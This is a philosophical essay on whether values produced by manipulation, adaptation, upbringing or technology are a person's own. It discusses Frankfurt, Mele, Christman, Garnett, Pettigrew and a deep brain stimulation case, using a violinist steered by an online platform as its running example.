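Even if the objection succeeds, approval might still be necessary for an interest to be one's own, in which case the regretful violinist's interest in her figures is not her own. Premise 1 only has to describe something possible, although the objection matters more in practice if technologies often do what the premise describes. Premise 4 is the one people dispute, and its support comes mostly from examples.

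### Ann and Beth

The best-known example is by the philosopher Alfred Mele, whom McKenna (2012) quotes at length in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over many years, and is sure such hours would spoil her life.

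Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to find out why Ann is so productive. He also hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same ranking of values as Ann and remove all the values that compete with it. Beth now loves long days in the office. The change surprises her, and she supposes she has grown tired of her old life. When she examines her new values critically, she approves of them, because she judges them by the same priorities Ann would use.

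On the endorsement account, Beth's devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is. This is hard to believe. Even McKenna, who defends theories like Frankfurt's, grants that examples of this kind have a lot of intuitive force.

The steered violinist's case is milder than Beth's. Nobody removed her love of playing well, and she changed over a year in which she could read the messages, think about them and talk to her friends. It is also less clear that anyone did this to her, since the software found the messages by trial and error. Someone could reasonably accept premise 4 for Beth and still doubt that it applies to the violinist.

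Philosophers mostly discuss such examples in connection with moral responsibility. Some argue that a manipulated person isn't responsible for what she does, and that she is no different in any way that matters from someone whose genes and upbringing determined what she would do. They conclude that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. Philosophers who give what McKenna calls a hard-line reply say that the manipulated person is responsible after all. Those who give a soft-line reply accept that she isn't, but point to a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. A defender of the endorsement account has the same options. She can reject premise 4 and say that Beth's new values are authentic, or she can add a condition to the account so that it no longer implies that they are.

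### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt holds that endorsement counts even when someone else produced it. In 1975, responding to a critic who had imagined a devil or a neurologist controlling someone's mind, he argued that if a person identifies with what moves her to act, it is irrelevant what caused her to act or to identify with it. In a later reply, which McKenna also quotes, he allowed that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, but held that she would then be responsible for what she did with it, writing that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts."

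Frankfurt's reason is that circumstances beyond people's control shape everyone. An illness or a war can change someone radically without making her any less responsible, and he sees no reason why a change that somebody planned should be different. His only condition is that the new desires fit reasonably well with the rest of her mind, since otherwise they are not really hers.

This is most convincing about blame. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses another of Mele's examples, in which a different Beth is covertly manipulated into becoming a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, her victim can reasonably resent it. By treating her own desires as a good enough reason to hurt him, she has shown how little he matters to her, and her ill will is real wherever it came from.

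But one can agree with Talbert about blame and still think that something has gone wrong with this Beth's control over her own life. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett argues that compatibilists can defend the claim that manipulated people may be fair targets for praise and blame, but should reject the claim that they may be paragons of agency. The question about authentic values seems closer to the second claim. A colleague who finds the industrious Beth neglectful may be right to complain to her, but that doesn't show that she is living by her own values.

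Frankfurt's requirement that desires fit together also has the awkward consequence that more thorough manipulation strengthens the case for calling the new value authentic. Suppose the brainwashers had given Beth a love of long hours but left her attachment to her friends and her garden. The new love would have conflicted with the old ones, and Frankfurt could have said that it was not really hers. Because the brainwashers in fact removed everything that might conflict with it, he has to say that it is hers.

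He could reply that the dean wronged Beth by destroying values she had and wanted to keep, but that her new values are still her own. This is a good reply, and it explains much of the horror of the case. It would also let the steered violinist complain about what the platform did while keeping her wish for an audience. But accepting it means giving up the idea that authenticity protects people from others who would run their lives, because Beth would count as living by her own values even though the dean chose them.

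### What history might add

Anyone unwilling to accept this can add a historical condition, a requirement on how a person acquired her value. McKenna compares this with sunburn. Two burns may look exactly alike, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. A positive historical condition requires that the person's past include something, such as a time when she took responsibility for what motivates her, while a negative one requires only that it not include something, such as brainwashing.

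Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, gives one of the most exact proposals. He starts with a woman whose culture has fiercely taught her that women should be humble and subservient to their husbands. She moves to a country full of opportunities for women, but she stays with a husband who abuses her and who tells her that she can leave whenever she likes. She doesn't want to leave. Christman thinks that she is unfree because of how she came to have her desires. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

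1. she was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed;
2. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
3. her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless she had autonomously chosen to expose herself to that influence; and
4. the judgments involved in this reflection, and the desires she ends up with, are minimally rational, meaning that they contain no manifest inconsistencies.

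Christman's conditions concern how a desire formed, not which desire resulted. A man who loves his rival's sister may once have been horrified at the thought, but on Christman's view what matters is his attitude to how he came to love her. Christman offers the conditions as a replacement for identifying with a desire, but a defender of the endorsement account could require both identification and the conditions.

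Mele's proposal, as McKenna summarises it, is that a person does not act freely on a value if it is "unsheddable" and she acquired it by coercive means that bypassed her capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain her values. A value is unsheddable over some period if she can't get rid of it or much weaken it during that time. For Mele, an unsheddable value is a problem only if she acquired it in that way. McKenna points out that he couldn't stop caring about his wife's welfare this afternoon if he tried, and the same is true of most people's deepest values.

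Both proposals give the expected verdict on the industrious Beth. The brainwashers bypassed her judgment entirely, and she would have resisted if she had known what they were doing, since she had already refused to be persuaded.

### A platform, an upbringing and a conversion

The glad violinist probably satisfies both proposals too. Her platform showed her its figures openly, and she was able to think about them as she came to care about them. If she had stopped in the spring to consider how they were affecting her, she might well have carried on.

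Christman's conditions are harder to apply to the steered violinist. In January, if someone had told her how the software chose its messages, she would probably have turned them off. By December she might have laughed and left them on. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted the development as it happened, but it took a year, and she was changing throughout. Her wish for an audience is not autonomous if her January reaction counts, but it may be if her December reaction does.

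She probably meets Mele's condition, which seems to be a weakness in the condition. She read every message and decided for herself that she was touching people's lives, so the software did not bypass her judgment. But the platform showed her a great deal of praise and very little else. One could broaden "bypass" to cover a biased selection of evidence, but it might then also cover a proud mother who mentions only the good reviews.

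A woman whose parents raised her in a strict faith may still hold it at forty. She had no say in her upbringing, but Christman doesn't require her to have had one. On his account, the faith is autonomously hers unless, looking back, she would not have wanted such an upbringing to shape her, or it was so manipulative that she can't reflect on it clearly. Mele's condition is harder to apply to her early years, since a child of four has few capacities for critical assessment that anyone could bypass.

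Garnett distinguishes such upbringings by imagining two schools. At Indoctrination High, the teachers instil their beliefs and values as a rigid system that no evidence can shake. At Enlightened College, they teach pupils to question what they have learned and revise it if necessary. Both schools shape what their pupils want, but Garnett argues that the graduates of Indoctrination High are more subject to their teachers' wills. Their teachers had a more specific aim, since they wanted pupils to hold these particular beliefs rather than whatever turns out to be true. They also made it much more likely that the pupils would act as intended decades later. If the believer's parents encouraged her to argue with them, she is in this respect more independent than a neighbour whose parents taught her that doubt is a sin, even if the two women now say the same prayers.

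Sudden conversions raise another difficulty, because it is unclear whether they "bypass" a person's critical capacities. Suppose a widower who has never been religious goes into a church to get out of the rain, hears the choir and comes out a believer, without weighing any arguments. If bypassing his critical capacities just means not using them, the conversion bypassed them. But falling in love would bypass them too, and it would be odd to call all love inauthentic. If it means that someone prevented him from using them, the conversion did not bypass them, because he could have stopped to think it over. The second reading is better, and it fits McKenna's mention of coercive means.

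The widower could also pass Christman's test, since he may have no objection to music moving him, even if a year ago he would have hated the thought of becoming religious. But Christman lists emotional stress among the things that cloud reflection, and the man was grieving. If his grief is the only reason he did not resist, his faith fails the test. This seems too strict. Grief can distort judgment, but some people learn through it what they care about, and it's hard to tell which has happened without already having a view on whether the change was really his.

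### Objections to historical conditions

Garnett uses a regress to argue that nobody chose their first values. People choose on the basis of what they already want or value. If they also chose those wants and values, they did so on the basis of earlier ones. Since nobody has made infinitely many choices, everyone must be moved partly by wants or values they did not choose. A historical condition that required people to choose their values from the start would imply that no value is authentic.

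This is a serious problem for the most demanding positive conditions, but not for Christman's or Mele's. Christman asks only whether the person would have resisted, and Mele asks only whether certain things are absent from her past. Both still need to explain why it matters that an unchosen value came from a dean rather than from a parent or the weather.

Garnett answers that the dean subjects Beth to a foreign will. Roughly, someone who gets a person to do something does not subject her to his will if she can understand what he intends and how he plans to achieve it, and would not repudiate his intention if she knew of it. Her failure to repudiate it must not come from subjection to someone else's will. When a smoker hires a hypnotist to help her quit, he serves her purposes even though he doesn't reason with her. Most people are also happy to let a charity appeal to their emotions. Beth,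 however, would have been appalled by the dean's plan.

On Garnett's account, subjection to another person's will comes in degrees. It is greater the more strongly the person would repudiate the intention, the more the influence raises the chance that she will act as intended, and the more specific the intention is. This explains why a nagging colleague threatens Beth less than the brainwashers do. The account is less helpful with the steered violinist, because perhaps nobody intended her to come to want an audience and be glad of it. At most, the company intended people to post more, by whatever means worked, which is a fairly unspecific intention. If it did not intend even that, she was not subject to anyone's will. Yet she has changed just as much as if someone had planned it. So if something is wrong with how she acquired her value, subjection to another person's will can't be the whole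 problem.

A more troubling objection is that the process may have shaped the reflection that is supposed to judge it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral philosophy, a manipulated or oppressed person's judgments about herself may be just as tainted as her everyday decisions. If someone explains the software to the steered violinist today, she may say that everybody needs encouragement and that she is grateful for it, but she learned to see encouragement this way from the messages.

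Christman tries to exclude such cases by ruling out factors that inhibit reflection. This works well for drugs and exhaustion, which would impair anyone's thinking on any subject. The steered violinist, however, can think as clearly as ever. Her standards have changed, but gradually, as people's standards do when they grow up or make new friends. Calling her reflection distorted requires knowing which changes of standard are distortions, and that is very close to the question the historical condition was meant to answer. The regress that troubled the endorsement account returns, because one can always ask what gives authority to the reflection that approves of the history.

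The philosopher Mirja Pérez de Calleja argues that the main theories of autonomy, including historical ones, can't explain why people who have undergone a subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination lack autonomy even when they reflect on their values and endorse them. She proposes adding a condition about the person's emotions.

This could happen in a loving family. Suppose the believer's parents never forbade a question, but went quiet and looked sad when she asked one, and were especially warm to her afterwards. As an adult, she can state the arguments against her faith fairly and explain why she rejects them. She knows how her parents raised her and is thankful for it. Her reasoning itself isn't faulty, but whenever she begins to take one of the arguments seriously, she feels a dread of being alone and stops before she reaches a conclusion that would frighten her.

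If an emotional condition requires that a person be able to face giving up a value without this sort of dread, it gives a plausible result here. It might also identify a violinist who couldn't think about closing her account without panicking. But most parents can't calmly imagine no longer caring about their children, and their love is surely their own. A good version of the condition would have to distinguish people who can't consider giving up a value because they are afraid from people who can't consider it because they care so much.

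The last objection is that, under historical conditions, two people with the same mind can differ in whether their values are authentic. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth have the same ranking of values and the same arguments for it. Each could explain equally thoughtfully why she was still in the office at midnight. It may seem arbitrary to say that one of them is living by her own values and the other isn't.

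But a difference in history can matter even when nothing else differs. McKenna gives the example of two equally drunk drivers who crash. One chose to drink and drive, while the other was forced to swallow two bottles of tequila and put behind the wheel. Only the first is to blame. McKenna thinks every theory, including Frankfurt's, should accept this, because responsibility for a present act can derive from an earlier free one. The dispute is about whether history also matters when the act's freedom doesn't derive from an earlier act. So the objection is not decisive, but the example doesn't show that the historical view is right about Beth either.

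The objection is stronger if we consider Beth thirty years later. By then she has written books, taught hundreds of students and married someone she met at a conference, and she has never regretted any of it. If only the way she acquired her love of philosophy counts, that love will never be her own. Perhaps a value can become hers through what she does with it afterwards. But she would have done all of this on the basis of values the dean chose, so anyone who thinks it makes the value hers has partly returned to Frankfurt's view.

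### Sour grapes

People sometimes change what they want because of what they can get, without anyone planting a value in them. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, a preference formed by adjusting one's wants to what is available. He contrasted the fox with a Stoic, who might deliberately change his wants to suit his situation, knowing what he is doing and why. The fox is unaware that his wants are changing.

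Musicians can be like the fox. Suppose that the concert halls in the violinist's town close, and she can now find listeners only on the platform. She comes to think that live recitals were always rather stuffy, and she approves of her new preference as a sign that she has moved with the times. If a hall reopened next door, she might discover how much she had missed live recitals.

Christman considers a harder case, a chained slave who stops wanting to be free. If freedom is the ability to do what one wants, he seems to have become freer. Christman replies that this depends on what caused the change. If the chains forced the desire out of him, they still restrain the desires he had formed freely. Christman also imagines a Tibetan monk who has spent years meditating in one room and will never want to leave it. If someone then chains the door shut, Christman thinks the monk is no less free.

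The two cases differ in timing, because the monk had lost interest in leaving before the chain appeared. That makes it easier to believe that his contentment is his own, but timing can't be a general test, because people often have to adjust after a loss and can do it well.

Colburn argues that the fox's preference is inauthentic because the influence on him is covert. If the fox understood that he disliked the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, he could no longer dislike them for that reason. The Stoic, by contrast, can say exactly why he gave up wanting something and still not want it.

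Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more generally, arguing that many are rational and worth pursuing. He separates these from the sour-grapes kind by whether the person herself endorses them. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to what is available, but her love of teaching is still real. People adapt to their circumstances throughout their lives, so if adaptation always made a preference inauthentic, most older people would have few authentic preferences.

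Bruckner seems right that adaptation is not harmful in itself. But his test relies on endorsement, and people can adapt what they endorse as well as what they want. The violinist whose halls closed approves of her new taste because she has come to look down on her old one. Bruckner's test and Colburn's handle this case better together than either does alone. The injured violinist can say, "I love teaching, and I would never have found that out if I could still play," and still love teaching. The violinist whose halls closed may not be able to say, "I find recitals stuffy because there aren't any."

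The combination doesn't settle every case. The wife in Christman's example might say openly that her culture raised her to serve her husband, that another upbringing would have given her other wishes, and that she is glad to have had this one. She knows where her wishes came from and endorses them. People who still think something is wrong need a reason other than hidden causes or a lack of endorsement.

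### Hidden influence

Another proposal concerns whether the person could see the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits her vulnerabilities. The philosopher Robert Kane, whom McKenna quotes, similarly distinguishes forcing people to act against their will from controlling them covertly while they feel that they have made up their own minds. His example is the community in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. Its members can do whatever they want, but their founder has had them conditioned since childhood to want only what they can have.

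This test fits the steered violinist well. She saw the messages but not the selection behind them, so the influence on her was hidden in the way that matters, unlike the influence on the glad violinist. The test is also easier to apply than Colburn's, because one only has to find out what the company told her, not whether her gladness would survive the truth.

But the influence might have worked just as well if it had been disclosed. When researchers warned people that a writing assistant was biased, their attitudes still shifted. If the platform had displayed a notice saying "We choose messages that encourage you to post", the violinist would probably have read it once and carried on as before. It would be strange if that notice alone made her new value authentic. Some hidden influences are also harmless. If a father secretly leaves a good book where his daughter will find it and later tells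 her he did, she is unlikely to feel that her love of the book is any less her own.

Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that objections to automated influence, including the objection that it is manipulative, are stronger when they concern the whole system than when they concern what happens between a company and one user. A single encouraging message is trivial, but it is serious if a few companies can shape the behaviour of millions of people who have never had a say in whether companies should have that power. If Benn and Lazar are right, making each message more transparent would not solve the main problem.

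This seems a sound objection to the companies' power, but it doesn't settle whether the violinist's wish for an audience is her own. A legitimate government's campaign might leave people with values they would disown if they understood the campaign, while an illegitimate monopoly might introduce someone to the great love of her life. Secrecy is also best treated as evidence that people would object to an influence, since a company that hides what it is doing often has reason to think they would. On Garnett's account, the company's will is foreign to people because of their objection, not because of the secrecy.

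### Judging the value itself

None of the tests so far restricts what a person may value. Substantive accounts of autonomy add an outside standard, which may concern the content of her values, her ability to recognise what is right or her independence from other people's authority. Talbert describes Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of a vicious dictator, who grows up to act much as his father did. JoJo may approve of himself entirely, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong, and Wolf concludes that he is not responsible for it. His past matters to Wolf only because it left him unable to recognise moral reasons, so she could reach the same conclusion if he had lost that ability through a blow to the head.

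Natalie Stoljar applies an outside standard to oppression. She discusses women who take risks with contraception partly because they have absorbed the idea that respectable women don't plan to have sex. Such a woman may have weighed her options carefully and may endorse her decision. Stoljar thinks many feminists would still deny that she is autonomous, because the norm she is acting on is false and oppressive. In her view, theories that examine only how a person reflects can't explain this judgment. Stoljar's approach also explains what people find disturbing about the wife in Christman's example, however openly the wife describes her upbringing.

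Substantive accounts, which judge values by an outside standard, don't help with the violinists. Wanting people to hear one's music is a respectable value, so the standard will approve of it in both the glad violinist and the steered one. The same goes for Ann and Beth, since there is nothing wrong with loving philosophy. If someone can plant good values as well as bad ones, a standard for the values themselves can't distinguish planted values from a person's own. Substantive accounts are better suited to explaining why some people seem to live unfree lives even though nobody has manipulated them.

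Accounts that require a person to have correct values in order to be autonomous attract the charge of paternalism. Christman draws on Isaiah Berlin's warning that anyone who claims to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what they actually want, and bully or even torture them in the name of their own freedom. Christman therefore requires only that a person's beliefs and desires be free of manifest inconsistencies. He thinks a would-be tyrant would hardly ever know enough about someone's mind to show that she had such inconsistencies. If autonomy required correct values, the tyrant would only have to convince himself that hers were mistaken.

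A defender of outside standards can reply that whether a value is autonomous and whether anyone may interfere with it are separate questions. Christman himself notes that Berlin's argument conflates them, but adds that they are closely connected. Liberals rely on autonomy to resist paternalism, so if the wife's wish to stay with her husband is not autonomous, they will need some other reason to respect it.

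But there are reasons not to remove her from her home by force that don't depend on whether her wish to stay is authentic. An official who did so would probably frighten her, might well be wrong about her, and would give her one more person to obey. Someone who thinks her wish is inauthentic can still leave the decision to her, while making sure she has some money of her own and somewhere to go if she changes her mind.

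## Whether the earlier, later or idealised self should judge

When a person's values change, what she approves of often changes too, so she may oppose the change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Anyone who relies on endorsement must then say which self's endorsement counts. Usually nobody can consult the earlier self after the change, but in one medical case doctors could restore the patient's earlier self by adjusting a device.

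### A patient with two states

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his brain for deep brain stimulation, which uses electrical pulses to relieve problems with movement. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to decide about his own treatment. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but he became bedridden, and no setting restored both his judgment and his movement.

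That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose the ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) compares two readings of what gave this choice its authority. Walter Glannon reads the case in terms of autonomy and finds it paradoxical that an autonomous decision should take away the patient's capacity to make later ones. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that authenticity may have mattered more to the patient, since he may have felt like himself under stimulation and found life without it alienating. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculation, because it doesn't rest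 on anything the patient said.

A simpler explanation may be that he wanted to get out of bed. He might have accepted mania in order to walk, much as someone else accepts the side effects of a drug. He would then have endorsed living in the manic state without endorsing the grand plans he had in it. His consent may be a good reason to give him the treatment, but it doesn't show that everything he wanted under stimulation was his own. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) distinguish the authenticity of a person's traits from the authenticity of her values. On this distinction, his recklessness may have been foreign to him even if he had valued his independence all his life.

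The doctors could set aside what he wanted while manic because he was incompetent then. The choice would have been harder if stimulation had changed his personality but left him competent. Richter considers a patient who now treats everyone badly and feels authentic doing so. Richter thinks removing the device would intrude too far on this patient's autonomy, even if he had asked beforehand for doctors to remove it in such a case. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, also give weight to the person after the change. They point out that nearly everyone has to revise their self-understanding at some point, for instance after a divorce or the death of a partner. They think the important question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating.

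The steered violinist would say that hers was liberating. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes changes that are only temporary from changes that someone can also control. A cold is temporary, but nobody decides when it ends. Many effects of brain stimulation can be reversed by choice, and Pugh argues that this gives patients more opportunities to make autonomous decisions about their treatment. The man with Parkinson's disease had lived in both states before he chose between them, whereas the violinist can't get back the values she had a year ago by closing her account.

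### Two selves and two lives

Suppose we could ask the violinist before and after the change to rate two lives out of ten. In the old life she plays in her quartet, and in the new one she plays for a large audience online. With invented figures, her answers might be:

| | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 8 | 3 |
| Later self | 4 | 7 |

Each self endorses her own life. If prior endorsement decides the matter, the old life wins by 8 to 3. The obvious attraction of this rule is that nobody can change a person against her will and then justify it by citing her satisfaction.

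The 3 is the weak point. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't properly assess some changes in advance. They have to live through an experience such as becoming a parent to know what it is like, and the experience may also change what they care about. The violinist can't learn what having a large audience would be like for her by reading about musicians who have one.

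She could treat the rating as uncertain. If she thinks there is an even chance that the new life would be a 2 or a 10, its expected rating is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6,

which is still less than 8. But this only deals with her ignorance. If the 10 comes from a woman with different standards, the earlier violinist may ask why it should count. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That might be a good reason to try something, but a person can be curious about a life without approving beforehand of the values it will give her.

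Prior endorsement also gives the same verdict however the change turns out. Suppose the later self's ratings are different:

| | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 8 | 3 |
| Later self | 6 | 5 |

In the second table, both selves prefer the old life, and the violinist regrets having left it. Later endorsement can distinguish the two cases, because the later self prefers the new life by 7 to 4 in the first table and the old life by 6 to 5 in the second.

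But later endorsement is also easier to manufacture. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that he is firmly against adopting a child, but his government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees to adopt. Within months he loves the child more than anything, and when he learns how the government influenced him, he is glad that it did.

This passes a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which influence choices without removing any options. To pass, people must be happy, by their own standards, with both the result and how it came about. Yet the government's methods still seem incompatible with his autonomy. Being open with him afterwards doesn't resolve this, because he already knows the whole story and remains glad. As with Beth and the dean, one can accept that his new love is his own and still object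 to how the government produced it.

In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke considers an extreme case, a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she will be delighted that it is. Her wish to keep her old preferences doesn't protect her, since the machine can change that wish first. If later endorsement were all that mattered, there could be no objection to connecting everyone to the machine.

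Zinke considers a rule that people's existing preferences take priority and should be changed only when they can't be satisfied. This would spare most people the machine but still let a parent interest a daughter in painting if she longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. The rule seems sensible, but Zinke's difficulty is that a theory on which only satisfied preferences matter can't explain why existing ones should come first. Explaining that seems to require something like autonomy, which the endorsement account was supposed to help define.

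Pettigrew describes a dilemma for theories of autonomy. If a person has to endorse her preferences at the time she has them, a contented addict counts as autonomous. If she has to endorse them at some other time, many people changed by parenthood or emigration don't count, because they didn't endorse their new preferences beforehand. Second-order preferences don't resolve the dilemma, since they often change along with first-order ones.

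One could require both selves to agree. In the second table, both prefer the old life. In the first, neither life has the approval of both, so the rule gives no answer. This cautious rule is appealing when a company wants to change people, since it would need their approval both before and after. But as a test of whether a value is authentic, it would exclude the love of a father who had never wanted children. When the rule gives no answer, things also tend to stay as they are. This favours the earlier self before a change and the later self afterwards, so a company could benefit from the rule by changing people quickly.

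### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, with the present self making decisions for all of them, and prefers not to choose any one self as the judge. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he argues that the present self must take her future selves' values into account because her decisions affect those selves. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her, as the violinist's younger self did when she practised scales instead of going out. The present self may give her own values a little more weight, though these duties don't determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

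In the simplest version, the earlier self gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the later self gets the rest. For the first table, the totals are

old life: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*,

new life: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*.

The two totals are equal when *w* is 3/8, and the old life wins if the earlier self has more weight than that. With equal weights, the old life gets 6 and the new life 5. In the second table, the old life gets 6 + 2*w* and the new life 5 − 2*w*, so the old life wins at any weight.

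Pettigrew's own version differs slightly in that it evaluates an outcome by averaging the ratings of a person's past and present selves with those of the future selves who would exist if it came about. If the violinist stays in the quartet, the later self who would rate it at 4 will never exist, so her rating is not counted. Assuming the violinist would keep rating the quartet at 8, the old life gets 8 at any weight. The new life still gets 7 − 4*w*, which is never more than 7, so she should stay. She would have reason to leave only if her later self liked the new life much more. If that self rated it at 10, for example, the new life would get 10 − 7*w*, and leaving would be better when *w* was less than 2/7.

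This seems right, because a self who never comes to exist can't be disappointed with the quartet. But the answer can then change once she has left. Suppose the earlier self's weight is 0.2 throughout. Before the change, the old life gets 8 and the new life 6.2, so she should stay. Afterwards the later self is real, and her low opinion of the quartet counts. If going back would not restore her old values, the old life now gets 4.8 and the new life still gets 6.2, so she should not go back, even though she should not have left. People sometimes say this about their own lives, for instance when they regret emigrating but have since made friends and a home abroad.

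Response shift is a problem for this method too, since the two selves may use the rating scale differently. The method also favours anyone who can produce strong enthusiasm. A platform that turned her into someone who rated the new life at 10 would have strengthened the case for the change. One could give manipulated selves less weight, but that would reintroduce a historical condition and its difficulties. Pettigrew leaves open whether some selves deserve more weight than others.

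He offers the weights as an answer to how people should choose, not as a test of authenticity, and he thinks autonomy raises a further problem. He imagines that at one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for half an hour. An app that cuts him off after five minutes gives him what he wants at one o'clock, but takes away the option he will want at five past. The app reduces his later self's autonomy if each self has its own, but if autonomy belongs to the whole person, installing the app may be a way of running his own life.

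In this example, the selves before and after the temptation agree, which makes it easier to overrule the one in between. The patient with Parkinson's disease agreed to something far more restrictive when he let doctors commit him to a ward. His consent seems to be a good reason to treat the arrangement as his own choice, but his manic self had to live with it. This is a reason to turn down the stimulation from time to time, if this is safe, and ask him again.

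Another way to overrule one of the selves is to say that she isn't the person's true self. Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, argues that theories of authenticity as self-creation can't deal with certain cases, and defends an account of the true self based on seven conditions. He still thinks that people could use technology to improve their mood or personality in a fully authentic way. A true-self account needs evidence about the violinist beyond her two sets of ratings, since each self will probably say that she is the true one. In the experiments on this idea, people tended to see the true self in whatever changes they approved of.

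### Approved changes that run in a circle

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker studied people who come to favour whatever they have, and called their preferences adaptive. Unlike the fox in the fable, such people need not be deceiving themselves. He considered sequences of changes and asked at each step whether a person approves of the next change, judging by her preferences at that point. One life then counts as better than another if a chain of approved changes leads from the second to the first. These comparisons make sense only if no chain of approved changes runs in a circle, since otherwise a life could count as better than itself.

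In the first table, neither self would approve of moving to the other's life, so the two lives remain unranked. In the second, the earlier self would not approve of leaving the earlier life and the later self would approve of going back to it, so the earlier life is better.

A simple circle would arise if the grass always looked greener on the other side. The violinist would leave the quartet gladly and then just as gladly return to it. People who come to favour what they have don't do this, because once they have moved, they prefer the new life to the one they left. But with three lives there can still be a circle. Suppose she could also teach, and her ratings in each life are:

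| | Quartet | Online | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| While in the quartet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| While online | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| While teaching | 3 | 1 | 2 |

While in the quartet, she wants to go online. Once online, she is glad she left the quartet and wants to teach. Once teaching, she is glad she left the platform and wants to rejoin the quartet. Once back in the quartet, she is glad she gave up teaching and wants to go online again.

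Her preferences at any one time are not irrational. Strohmaier and Messerli describe the usual requirement of transitivity, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and each row of the table satisfies it. The violinist also endorses every move both before and after she makes it. So each step counts as an improvement even under the demanding rule that both selves must agree, although after three steps she is back where she started. A company that sold courses for each new career could keep her changing careers and paying for courses, with her full approval. Unlike the rule that both selves must agree, von Weizsäcker's condition rules out such cases.

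Avoiding circles makes the comparisons consistent, but it doesn't show that the preferences behind them are the person's own. Suppose the steered violinist's platform persuades her each week to become slightly more interested in audiences. Each week she approves of the next small step, and she never wants to go back. By December, these approved steps have led from her old life to a new one, so the new life counts as better. Yet in January she would have rejected the whole change if anyone had described it to her. Protecting people from gradual steering would therefore require asking them about the whole change as well as the next step.

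### What an idealised self would want

Both of the violinist's selves may be wrong about the lives they are rating. The earlier one doesn't know what it is like to have a large audience, and the later one may have forgotten what she loved about the quartet. One might therefore consult her ideal preferences instead. Zinke cites the philosopher Richard Arneson, who defines these as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning.

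Peter Railton developed this idea in the 1980s as an account of what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton considers what the idealised Lonnie would want for Lonnie as he actually is, because the idealised Lonnie wouldn't need a drink himself.

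Such an adviser would know both of the violinist's lives intimately and might rate the old one at 7 and the new one at 6. This would break the tie between her selves without privileging either. The adviser would also correct simple mistakes, such as believing that her viewers are people when most are automated accounts.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal for humanity as a whole, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. His *coherent extrapolated volition* is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would act on these wishes where they agreed with one another.

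Railton's account concerns what is good for someone. Whether a value is her own is a different question, as it is for Frankfurt's willing addict. *Becoming more oneself?* makes a similar point about people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. These patients cared particularly about whether they had become more or less themselves. The paper argues that liking one's new self can't be the only test of this, because coming closer to one's ideal self is not the same as becoming more oneself.

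Connie Rosati questions whether a single fully informed point of view is possible. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, as well as the facts about it. But living one life affects how a person experiences the next. Someone who had been famous first might find playing in a quartet restful or dull, while someone who had spent twenty years in a quartet might find fame thrilling or vulgar. Neither order is obviously correct, and the adviser can't have both sets of first impressions.

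A small model shows how the order of experiences can change the result. Let 0 stand for caring only about playing well and 1 for caring only about the size of one's audience. The violinist starts at 0.5. Living vividly through a great success moves her halfway from her current position to 1, and living through a quiet evening of chamber music moves her halfway to 0. If the success comes first, she goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If the quiet evening comes first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. The same two experiences therefore leave her caring more about playing well in the first case and more about the size of her audience in the second.

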